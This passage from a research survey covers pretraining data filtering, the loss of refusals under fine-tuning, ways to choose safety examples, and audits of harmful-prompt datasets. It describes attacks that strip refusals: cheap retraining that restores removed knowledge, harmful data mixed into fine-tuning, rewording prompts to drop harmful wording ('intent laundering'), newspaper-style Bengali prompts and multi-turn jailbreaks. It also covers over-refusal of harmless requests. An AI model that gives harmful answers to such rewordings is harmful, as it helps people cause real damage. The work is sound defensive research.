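A model might piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that no filter would flag. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, and treats whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

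Deep Ignorance is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because its filtered models learnt from hundreds of millions of unreviewed documents and still scored at about chance on the cloze test. But the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so models of this size learnt little of the tested material even without filtering.

A model's test score doesn't show how well a filter worked, because a low score may come from weak learning, and a high score may come from inference rather than from documents the filter missed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these effects in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and because a public database records which proteins are viral, they could remove viral proteins by label rather than by guesswork.

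Researchers compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As size increased, models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The filtered models must have learnt this mostly from other proteins, although this version of the filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widened with size. Rathi and Radford found the same for medical text in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

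Larger models can therefore infer more of what the filter removed but still fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed.

Missed documents matter even in small models. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier but lowered performance on everything else. Their experiment does not cover the case where a blocklist misses nearly all the text of one kind, as it may, because random errors leave behind a little of every kind.

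Selecting text by its effect on the model does not require telltale words, and might help with data whose content gives no sign of harm. *Bergson* (2026) further trained a filtered Deep Ignorance model on a mixture of texts and estimated how much each token contributed to its biosecurity score. Removing tokens according to these estimates increased the model's error on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random. However, 85% of the mixture came from papers on the tested subjects, so the experiment does not show whether the method would find rare influential passages in ordinary web text.

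### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the tested subjects. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It failed after a small amount of the same training. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid it, though this had no such effect on the filtered models.

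This is a large advantage over earlier safeguards, but the attack is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing. "Reversing" slightly overstates the result, since the filtered models had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones, but O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker little. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

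Some filtered models relearn the removed subject much sooner. In *DETER* (2026), which again used medicine as the unwanted subject, a filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When training had also pushed the model away from medical text, it needed 2.09 million tokens. These models had trained on only about 21 billion tokens, and predicting medical text is probably easier to relearn than answering expert questions.

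### Information in the prompt

Filtering pretraining data cannot stop a model from using information it later reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with Claude's help, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models scored near chance when given only the questions, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Even a perfect filter would have this weakness, because a model can learn how to read and reason from harmless text.

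This matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model, although a model may still help a beginner understand it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the models were trained further and then questioned with the abstract supplied.

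Filtering also seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of small models from another project, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples. They suspect this is because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, while toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge.

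## Choosing safety examples for fine-tuning by embedding similarity

Filtering pretraining data does little to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, so developers teach models to refuse them later in training. Those refusals can weaken when a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller dataset). To preserve the refusals, developers add a limited number of safety examples to that dataset, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Several teams have used embeddings to choose these examples, but they disagree about what the examples should resemble.

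### How harmless data weakens refusals

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. Its reply then began with advice on planning the robbery. After the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, the model still refused.

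Fine-tuning eight models on ordinary data produced 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Collections of general instructions caused most of the increase, while maths and medical questions mostly had little effect.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity, and it still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version. That may be why a few hundred example refusals can repair so much, since the models only have to relearn to refuse.

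Adding every available safety example is a poor solution. Good examples are expensive to produce, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on more safety examples refused more harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

### Similarity to the customer's task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, ranked safety examples by how much they resemble the customer's data:

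1. Take the 7,774 harmful prompts in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and pair each with a safe answer from Llama 2 Chat.
2. Compute embeddings for these pairs and for the customer's examples, using a chat model without safety training.
3. Score each safety example by its average cosine similarity to all the customer's examples.
4. Form three sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples: the most similar, the least similar and a random selection.

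They trained a separate model on each set, together with 52,000 ordinary conversations. After this safety training, they fine-tuned each model on the customer's data. They then gave it harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test, and a moderation model judged the answers.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B with sets of 5,000. SAMSum is a collection of chat messages with summaries.

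| Customer's data | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 100 harmless lists | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but their direction is consistent. Across four models, four customer datasets and both set sizes, models trained with the least similar set gave fewer unsafe answers than those trained with the most similar set in 31 of 32 comparisons, and fewer than those trained with the random set in 30. The largest gap between the least and most similar sets was 20 points, for the small model Gemma-2-2B.

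Hsiung and colleagues suggest that later training more easily undoes refusals learnt from a narrow range of examples close to the customer's data. That may not explain the whole gap, because these examples also seem to have taught refusal less well from the start. For three of the four models, the versions trained on the 5,000 most similar examples already had a rate of unsafe answers five to nine points higher before any customisation.

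For Llama-2-7B, using all the safety data worked better than using any selection from it. Selection matters more when a provider must work with a small set, or can choose between models trained on different sets. Hsiung and colleagues propose that providers compare a customer's data with each model's safety data and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. Providers can also add safety examples during fine-tuning. On Alpaca, adding them reduced unsafe answers from 39.7% to 17.3% for the model trained on the least similar set, and from 44.7% to 27.7% for the model trained on the most similar set.

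"Least similar" here means least similar to the customer's task, not to familiar harms, and every example in all three sets came from BeaverTails. The HEx-PHI requests came from a separate collection, but the experiment did not leave any kind of harm out of the safety data and then test the models on it, so it does not establish how they would respond to new harms.

### The damage from similar harmless examples

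The same study also looked at which ordinary data does the most damage. An earlier method, by He and colleagues, ranks ordinary examples by their similarity to 100 harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples weakens refusals considerably, and most of those examples are requests for lists.

Hsiung and colleagues also selected examples without using any harmful ones. They divided Alpaca into 20 clusters by embedding, chose a cluster of list requests and drew 100 examples from it at random. A typical one asks for three tips for staying healthy. They found that these examples did 15.7% more damage to refusals than examples selected for resembling harmful data. In Dolly, another collection of instructions, a cluster that included requests to sort singers from DJs did 16.3% more damage than the Dolly examples selected for resembling harmful data.

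A provider that checks only whether customers' data resembles known harmful examples could therefore miss some of the most damaging material. But the result does not show that every tight cluster is dangerous. The team chose the list cluster after seeing that He and colleagues' method had picked out lists, so knowledge of harmful examples indirectly influenced the choice.

### Similarity to each category of harm

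Pham and colleagues ignored the customer's task and looked for safety examples that resemble known categories of harm. Their pool held 2,483 instructions with safe responses. One of their rules works as follows:

1. From BeaverTails, collect examples that have exactly one of its 14 harm labels.
2. Calculate each candidate's average cosine similarity to the examples in each category.
3. Assign the candidate to the category with the highest average.
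4. Keep the same number of top-scoring candidates from every category.

In symbols, the score of candidate x for category c is

s(c, x) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ cos(b, x)

where the sum runs over the n reference examples b in the category.

They compared this with three other rules. Plain random sampling ignores categories. Balanced random sampling draws equally from every category. The "most typical" rule takes the examples closest to the centre of each category. A category's centre is the average embedding of the candidates that a language model has assigned to it.

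The team added the chosen examples to 20,000 from Alpaca, fine-tuned Llama 2 on the mixture, and gave it 700 harmful prompts. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Selection | 50 examples | 150 | 350 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Balanced random | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
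| Balanced random, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Average similarity | 2.04 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Most typical | 2.06 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Balancing the categories helped most at 150 examples, and keeping only refusals of harmful requests helped further. At 1,000 examples, the selection included two fifths of the pool, so the choice of rule could make less difference to which examples were selected.

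Choosing the most typical examples worked well with 150 examples but was slightly worse than random sampling from 350 onwards, both here and on a second test, SALAD-Bench. This may be because typical examples are so alike that extra ones add little. But the average-similarity rule also favours typical examples. If all embeddings have length 1, ranking by average similarity to a group gives the same order as ranking by similarity to the group's centre. The two rules differ mainly in where their categories and reference examples come from, yet with 1,000 examples the average-similarity rule did best and choosing the most typical examples did worst.

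Chance may account for some of this, because the team ran each of these two rules only once at each size. With refusals only, the average-similarity rule scored 1.39 with 100 examples and 1.44 with 150, although more examples should have helped. The study's abstract gives a 41% reduction in harm for 0.05% extra data. That reduction matches the score of 1.39, but the 100 examples behind that score are 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

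Pham and colleagues write that diversity helps safety training generalise to unseen harmful inputs. The prompts in their main test were new to the model, but they came from the same 14 categories used for selection. SALAD-Bench uses other prompts, including ones designed to trick a model, but the team does not report separate results for harms missing from the safety pool. Examples of a harm outside the 14 categories would have no quota of their own. The average-similarity rule would assign them to the nearest category, where they would probably rank too low to be selected. The team acknowledges that the fixed list of categories is a limitation and suggests finer or adaptive categories.

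### Relevance and diversity

A customer may also deliberately include harmful examples to remove a model's refusals. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, simulated this attack by mixing harmful requests and harmful answers into a set of maths problems, with one such pair for every ten problems. They defended the model with refusals equal in number to 3% of the customer's data.

Their selection rule first gives each safety example a relevance score q, its cosine similarity to the closest item in the customer's data. Then it looks for a set S that is both relevant and varied:

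score(S) = det(L_S) × ∏ q_i^(2β)

L_S is a table of the similarities between the chosen examples, and det is its determinant, which shrinks towards zero as the examples become more alike. The product multiplies the relevance of every chosen example, and β, which the team set to 4, controls the weight given to relevance.

Without the relevance part, this is a determinantal point process, a standard model that gives each possible set a probability proportional to det(L_S). For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero when the examples are identical.

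Suppose a team can keep two of three refusals (the numbers here are invented). A and B are both refusals to explain how to pick a lock, with relevance scores of 0.95 and 0.94. C is a refusal to write a threatening letter, with a relevance score of 0.90. The similarity between A and B is 0.95, and C's similarity to each of them is 0.30.

| Pair | Relevance part | Determinant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
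| A and B | 0.404 | 0.098 | 0.039 |
| A and C | 0.286 | 0.910 | 0.260 |
| B and C | 0.262 | 0.910 | 0.239 |

Ranking by relevance alone would select A and B, but the combined score selects A and C because that pair scores more than six times as high. Comparing every possible set would take far too long with a large pool, so SPARD repeatedly adds the example that raises the score most.

After each training step on the customer's data, SPARD uses the safety examples to check how well the model still reproduces a safe answer. If the model does too badly, SPARD moves the model's parameters back towards safe behaviour.

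The next table shows how often Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers, averaged over four attacks. The original model did so for 19.0% of the test requests, and fine-tuning without any defence raised this to 87.9%.

| Safety examples | With the correction | Mixed into the data, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity | 58.82% | 82.11% |
| Random | 15.85% | 73.59% |
| Highest similarity | 16.51% | 74.62% |
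| Relevance and diversity | 9.45% | 74.90% |

With the correction, the combined rule led to 9.45% harmful answers, compared with 16.51% for the most similar examples, and accuracy on the maths problems stayed about the same. Selecting only for similarity was no better than selecting at random. In a plot of the embeddings, the most similar examples form a tight cluster around the attack data, so they probably repeat one another.

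The correction itself made a much larger difference. With random examples, it cut the rate from 73.59% to 15.85%. Without the correction, the combined rule did no better than random selection or simple similarity.

Rewarding variety is safer here than it was for k-centers because every candidate in SPARD's pool responds to a harmful request, whereas k-centers chose from a pool of mostly irrelevant images. But the rule can only select for variety among harms already in the pool. Chen, Jiang and colleagues drew the safety examples, the attacks and the test requests from the same four collections, so the test doesn't cover harms missing from the pool. Two of the collections are also rewordings of the other two, so some test requests may have appeared in the safety pool in different words unless the team split the originals and their rewordings in the same way.

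### Opposite advice about similarity

Hsiung and colleagues favour safety examples unlike the customer's data, while SPARD favours fairly similar ones. The results are compatible because the timing and content of the customer's data differ between the two settings.

In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, safety training came first and the customer's data could then undo it. SPARD keeps using the safety examples throughout customisation, so a refusal that closely resembles one of the attacker's examples can directly counteract that example.

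The customer data used to measure similarity also differed. In SPARD, it contained harmful requests from the same collections as the safety pool. A refusal to make a weapon will usually be closer to a request for a weapon than to a maths problem, so selecting safety examples similar to the customer's data mostly meant selecting those similar to the attack. With Alpaca and SAMSum, it meant selecting those similar to ordinary instructions and chat summaries.

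Hsiung and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 100 purely harmful examples, and there too the least similar safety data did better than the most similar in seven of eight comparisons. The attack data is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and timing is the more likely reason, but neither team varied timing alone.

SPARD's figure of 58.82% for the least similar examples is not a fair test of the earlier method, because Chen, Jiang and colleagues used those examples during customisation, whereas Hsiung and colleagues had recommended them for the training before it. A provider that prepares a model in advance and then adds more refusals during customisation might reasonably choose different examples for each stage.

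### The model's own failures

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, select safety examples based on where the model itself falls short. In a simple first test, they separated harmful requests that a model refused from those it answered unsafely, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models tested, fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to fewer harmful answers than fine-tuning on those it had refused. Since the refusals were identical, the difference must have come from the requests.

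The full method measures the size of each failure:

1. Collect 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 harmful answers, spread over 20 categories.
2. Record the model's internal activity for each one, and average it to find a "refusal" centre and a "compliance" centre in every layer of the network.
3. Have the model answer each request in the safety pool.
4. Score both the model's answer and the safe reference answer from the pool.
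5. Keep the examples with the largest gap between the two scores.

The refusal score R of a request with its answer is

R = average over layers of [cos(h, C_r) − cos(h, C_c)]

where h is the internal activity at the end of the answer, and C_r and C_c are the refusal and compliance centres. The gap is R for the safe reference minus R for the model's own answer. The similarity here is to refusing or complying, so the rule does not favour examples on a familiar subject.

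For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the reference scored 0.140 and the model's answer −0.100, a gap of 0.240. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model's answer was already a clearer refusal than the reference, so the gap was −0.024 and the example ranked low. The score may partly measure style. The model's Mount Rushmore answer opened with a warning that defacing the monument is illegal, although Zhang and colleagues report that it also contained harmful suggestions.

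They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers. The "balanced" and "typical" columns use the refusal-only rules of Pham and colleagues. Aegis is another safety dataset.

| Model and safety pool | No safety data | Random | Balanced | Typical | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 13.7% |
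| Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3, Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5, Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| Mistral, Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 32.7% | 30.0% |

DataRx had the lowest average in every row. Much of its drop from 59.2% to 13.7% in the first row comes from avoiding bad data. Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety data, probably because some of the supposedly safe answers do not refuse. One of these answers goes along with the idea of slipping an insect into someone's food. DataRx ranks such an example near the bottom. On the cleaner Aegis data, DataRx led balanced refusals by only one to three points. A later table in the same paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for Llama 3 with BeaverTails,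 but DataRx still does better than random selection there.

Using the model's own answers helps beyond removing bad examples. Zhang and colleagues ranked the pool first by the refusal score of the reference answer alone, which also favours clear refusals, and then by the gap between that score and the score of the model's own answer. Ranking by the gap did better in all six combinations of model and pool. It reduced unsafe answers from 6.7% to 3.2% for Llama 3 with BeaverTails, and from 45.4% to 40.2% for Mistral.

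This resembles how OpenAI searched for more training images near its image filter's errors. DataRx has the same limitation, in that it cannot reveal failures on kinds of requests missing from the pool.

It also examines the model before customisation, when some weaknesses have not yet appeared. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the bank-robbery request, so the request would have ranked low, but the model stopped refusing it after training on Alpaca. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reselects safety examples during training, using gradients to find those that conflict with the customer's task.

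Zhang and colleagues tested DataRx on requests from HEx-PHI and two other collections, not from the safety pools. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced one of these collections, DirectHarm4, which has 100 requests each on malware, phishing, drugs and disinformation. These are familiar harms, and Zhang and colleagues did not remove any of them from the safety pool before testing. Their results therefore show that the selected refusals work on new requests, but not whether they work on new kinds of harm. On Aegis, adding more safety examples sometimes increased unsafe answers. The team thinks this may happen when a selection covers too few risks and the model overfits to them.

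### Testing on a kind of harm left out of training

A new dataset is an easier test for a classifier than a new kind of harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the two for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71.1% when the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training, but 44.6% when they left out both datasets of such requests. These two datasets closely resemble each other, so leaving out only one still gave the classifier very similar examples to learn from.

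Accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.8% to 69.8%, on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into complying. The prompt groups are also types of attack rather than subjects such as fraud or weapons, and detecting a harmful prompt is a different task from refusing it.

Refusals may carry over to new subjects better than those classifiers did. The models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned could still distinguish harmful requests internally, including requests from sources their classifiers had not seen, though less reliably. Training on refusals about other subjects may be enough to make a model refuse requests involving a harm it already recognises, but it would not help with a harm the model fails to recognise.

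A direct test would remove one of the 14 BeaverTails categories from the safety pool, select examples from the rest, fine-tune the model and measure how often it answers prompts from the missing category harmfully. The evaluation set that Pham and colleagues used has about 50 prompts per category. If 20% of the answers were harmful, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 11 percentage points either way, so a test on one category would detect only a large effect. Repeating the test for all 14 categories would use the full 700 prompts. A SPARD run on the maths problems took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, so 14 such runs would take less than three days.

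## What public collections of harmful prompts contain and lack

The safety examples in the fine-tuning experiments came from public collections such as BeaverTails. Developers also use these collections to test finished models, and can use them as seeds when they search for more data, so repetition or gaps in a popular collection can affect a lot of later work.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open text datasets on language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were entirely in English. About half of the datasets were written by people, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations between users and models. The number of new datasets that took material from older ones rose from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024, and 10 of those 34 consisted entirely of older material.

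In 2026, two teams audited widely used collections of harmful prompts. One measured how much the prompts repeat one another, and the other checked whether certain words were missing from them.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, and the standard part of HarmBench has 200. Researchers use both to test whether models refuse, and they build other collections from them. For example, 25 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, another test, come directly from AdvBench.

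Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every prompt in a collection.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts.
3. Choose a threshold, and count a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reaches it. The rest are unique.
4. Do the same with an equal number of school maths problems from GSM8K, a public test of arithmetic reasoning.

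At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another one. The table gives the results at 0.85.

| Collection | Prompts | Unique prompts | Unique maths problems in an equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | about 11% | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 84% | 96.5% |

HarmBench is much less repetitive than AdvBench. For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 prompts from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench.

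The percentages depend heavily on the threshold, which has no agreed value. Many of the prompts open with similar instructions, which raises their similarity even when they ask for different things. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding network that reduces this effect. A comparison with harmful requests from real users would have been more informative than one with maths problems, because real requests may be repetitive too.

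Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench contains many versions of the same request. They did not analyse the range of topics, because they think most dataset creators handle that well. They work for Labelbox, a data company that publicised the study in *The AI safety illusion* and stands to gain if developers distrust free public data. However, anyone can download both collections and repeat the count.

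They also object to the wording of the prompts. The most frequent phrases include "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", which they say real attackers rarely use. When they removed the openly harmful wording and gave the prompts to ten models, the average share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. This suggests that both collections mostly test prototypical harms.

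Repetition also makes test results look more precise than they are. The developers of *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, found that their own 200 harm queries amounted to only 162 distinct ones. All the repetition came from one of their four sources. They point out that an error margin calculated for 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of

√(200 ÷ 162) ≈ 1.11

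AdvBench has 207 distinct prompts out of 520, so the same formula gives 1.58. If a model refuses 90% of the prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for 520 prompts but 4.1 points for 207. The measured refusal rate may also be too high if the model refuses the most repeated requests more often than the others.

Some professional model testers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also noticed the repetition. One said that BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same action. Another found AdvBench repetitive in its categories of risk as well as in its phrasing. This second criticism goes further than Golchin and Wetter's, but it is based on one person's impression rather than a count.

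### Bengali terms in English collections

Some harms have local names. In Bangladesh, "yaba" means pills of methamphetamine and caffeine, "hundi" is an informal network for sending money abroad, which criminals use to launder money, and "bKash" is a mobile payment service that fraudsters often target. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) searched twelve English safety collections, with 80,587 prompts in total, for 20 culturally specific terms like these.

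Of the 240 combinations of a term and a collection, 239 had no hits. The exception was "dowry", which appeared in one collection without any reference to Bangladesh. General English terms for the same kinds of harm were common, with "methamphetamine" appearing 290 times and "money laundering" 177 times. The prompts mentioned Bangladesh twice and India 85 times.

The number of different requests is well below 80,587. That figure is the sum of the twelve collections' sizes, so it double-counts the prompts that appear in both StrongREJECT and AdvBench. SORRY-Bench contributes 9,450 prompts, most of which are reworded versions of 440 basic requests.

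Islam and colleagues describe the twelve collections as safety training data, although most are test sets. But two that developers use for training, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, supply 65% of the prompts. The search covered 7,774 prompts from BeaverTails, the same number that Hsiung and colleagues had in their pool of safety examples. If these are the same prompts, none of Hsiung and colleagues' selection rules could have picked an example that names yaba or hundi.

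The audit is a keyword search, so it can show that words are missing but not whether the concepts are missing too. A model trained on refusals to help smuggle methamphetamine may learn most of what it needs to refuse a request about yaba. Islam and colleagues similarly write that the broad classes of harm are well represented but the terms Bangladeshi users write are not.

Their tests of two guard models also suggest that a guard can recognise a harm even when the twelve collections lack the word for it. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 97% of harmful prompts in formal Bengali and 93% of those in plain English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90% of the Bengali prompts and 99% of the English ones. But the tests included no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged nearly everything in Bengali would have scored just as well. The guards may also have learnt from Bengali data outside the collections.

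### Language and writing style

The same study tested how models respond to such harms. Its benchmark has 879 prompts in 17 categories, including acid attacks, child marriage and the sale of forged certificates. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, generated the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line.

Each prompt is in one of five styles, two in English and three in Bengali. Islam and colleagues collected answers from 18 models and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge them. It labeled an answer "partial" if it named methods or sources without usable details such as prices or scripts, and "harmful" if it included those details.

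| Style of the prompt | Partial or harmful answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from an institutional researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, as a newspaper investigation | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, as a casual message | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, as an official case file | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Whether models are less safe in Bengali than in English depends on the writing style and on what counts as unsafe. Compared with plain English, newspaper-style Bengali drew 13 percentage points more partial or harmful answers, while casual Bengali drew fewer. Fully harmful answers were less common in all three Bengali styles than in either English style.

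Style made a larger difference than language. In matched comparisons, newspaper-style prompts drew partial or harmful answers 17 percentage points more often than casual ones, and 17 of the 18 models showed this gap. Switching from plain English to newspaper-style Bengali had a more varied effect, raising the share of unsafe answers in 12 models and lowering it in six. The share rose from 14.5% to 87.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 87.9% to 77.0% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

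Islam and colleagues think the gap between newspaper and casual prompts arose because the models treated the newspaper prompts as journalism assignments. Of the 200 partial or harmful answers to newspaper prompts that they read, 194 were written as newspaper investigations, with the harmful details in the body of the article. Missing vocabulary can't explain the gap, because both kinds of prompt use the same local terms.

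Real newspapers also describe how trafficking rings recruit people, which complicates the measurement. The judging rules count an article as partially harmful if it names such tactics, and the benchmark has no legitimate reporting requests for comparison. Two native speakers labelled 300 answers as safe or unsafe, with an agreement score of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompts differed in stated purpose as well as style, because the casual ones present the writer as a friend in need of help.

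Nobody has yet added examples with the missing terms to a model's training data to see whether its answers improve. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their word search does not establish a cause.

### Whole categories missing in Hausa and Swahili

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 20 datasets for missing categories of harm rather than missing words, and assesses the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of each separately. It found no material on self-harm or sexual content that people had originally written in Hausa or Swahili. This is stronger evidence of a gap in coverage than the Bengali word search, though translated examples exist for some of the missing material.

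Dataset sizes can hide such gaps. One Swahili dataset has 101,014 labelled items, but it was built from three datasets already in the audit. Counting it as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data.

Translation can fill a gap only if it is good enough. One project used the same process to translate safety policies and conversations into Swahili and Hausa. The Swahili policies scored 93 for translation quality, but the Hausa policies scored 66, below the project's own threshold. The Hausa conversations scored 93, so the problem was not with Hausa in general.

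The effect of these gaps on current models is less clear. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023-era test in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. When other researchers repeated the test in 2026, they found that developers had largely fixed the weakness to single messages, but attacks spread over several messages still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues note that the multi-message data for Hausa and Swahili is almost all synthetic and machine-translated. This is consistent with the multi-message failures, but they did not test whether better data would fix them.

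Some researchers are writing prompts in languages that earlier collections left out. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) present 2,951 prompts written in Albanian, which earlier multilingual tests omitted or covered only by machine translation. The prompts are all in Standard Albanian, and the researchers warn that harmful slang often occurs in dialect and informal speech.

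### Protection for different groups

A collection can also cover hate speech but include few examples about some of the groups that hate speech targets. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43,961 English and Portuguese jailbreak prompts requesting hateful text about 16 minority groups. Each group had about 2,000 prompts in each language in which it was included.

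The 14 models refused prompts about some groups much more often than prompts about others. The table shows how far the average refusal rate for each group was above or below the overall average, in percentage points.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Larger models did not necessarily treat groups more equally. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 refused 2% of prompts overall, and the 32-billion-parameter version refused 16%. But the larger version refused 31% of the prompts about Black people and only 7% to 8% of those about people with mental or physical disabilities.

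Brito and colleagues suggest that the training data contains more American debate about some groups than about others, but they did not examine that data. They also built the prompts for each group from different hateful statements, some of which may have been harder to recognise than others.

Brito and colleagues' most useful experiment tested whether refusals carry over to a group missing from the training data. The fine-tuning studies had not left out any kind of harm in this way. Brito and colleagues removed every prompt about Native Americans from the training data, then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer refusals to its own harmful answers. The model's refusal rate on prompts about Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%. When they instead left out one of the four jailbreak methods, the refusal rate on prompts using that method rose from 6% to 39%.

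A gap in a collection may therefore do less damage than it seems, at least when the collection covers similar groups. Silcock and Löwe's classifier generalised much less well, but it started with hate against Muslims alone, while the Llama model was trained on many groups. However, Brito and colleagues included no harmless prompts in their tests, so the Llama model may have learnt to refuse more prompts of every kind.

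### Harmless requests with alarming words

Training on openly harmful prompts can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for this problem with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

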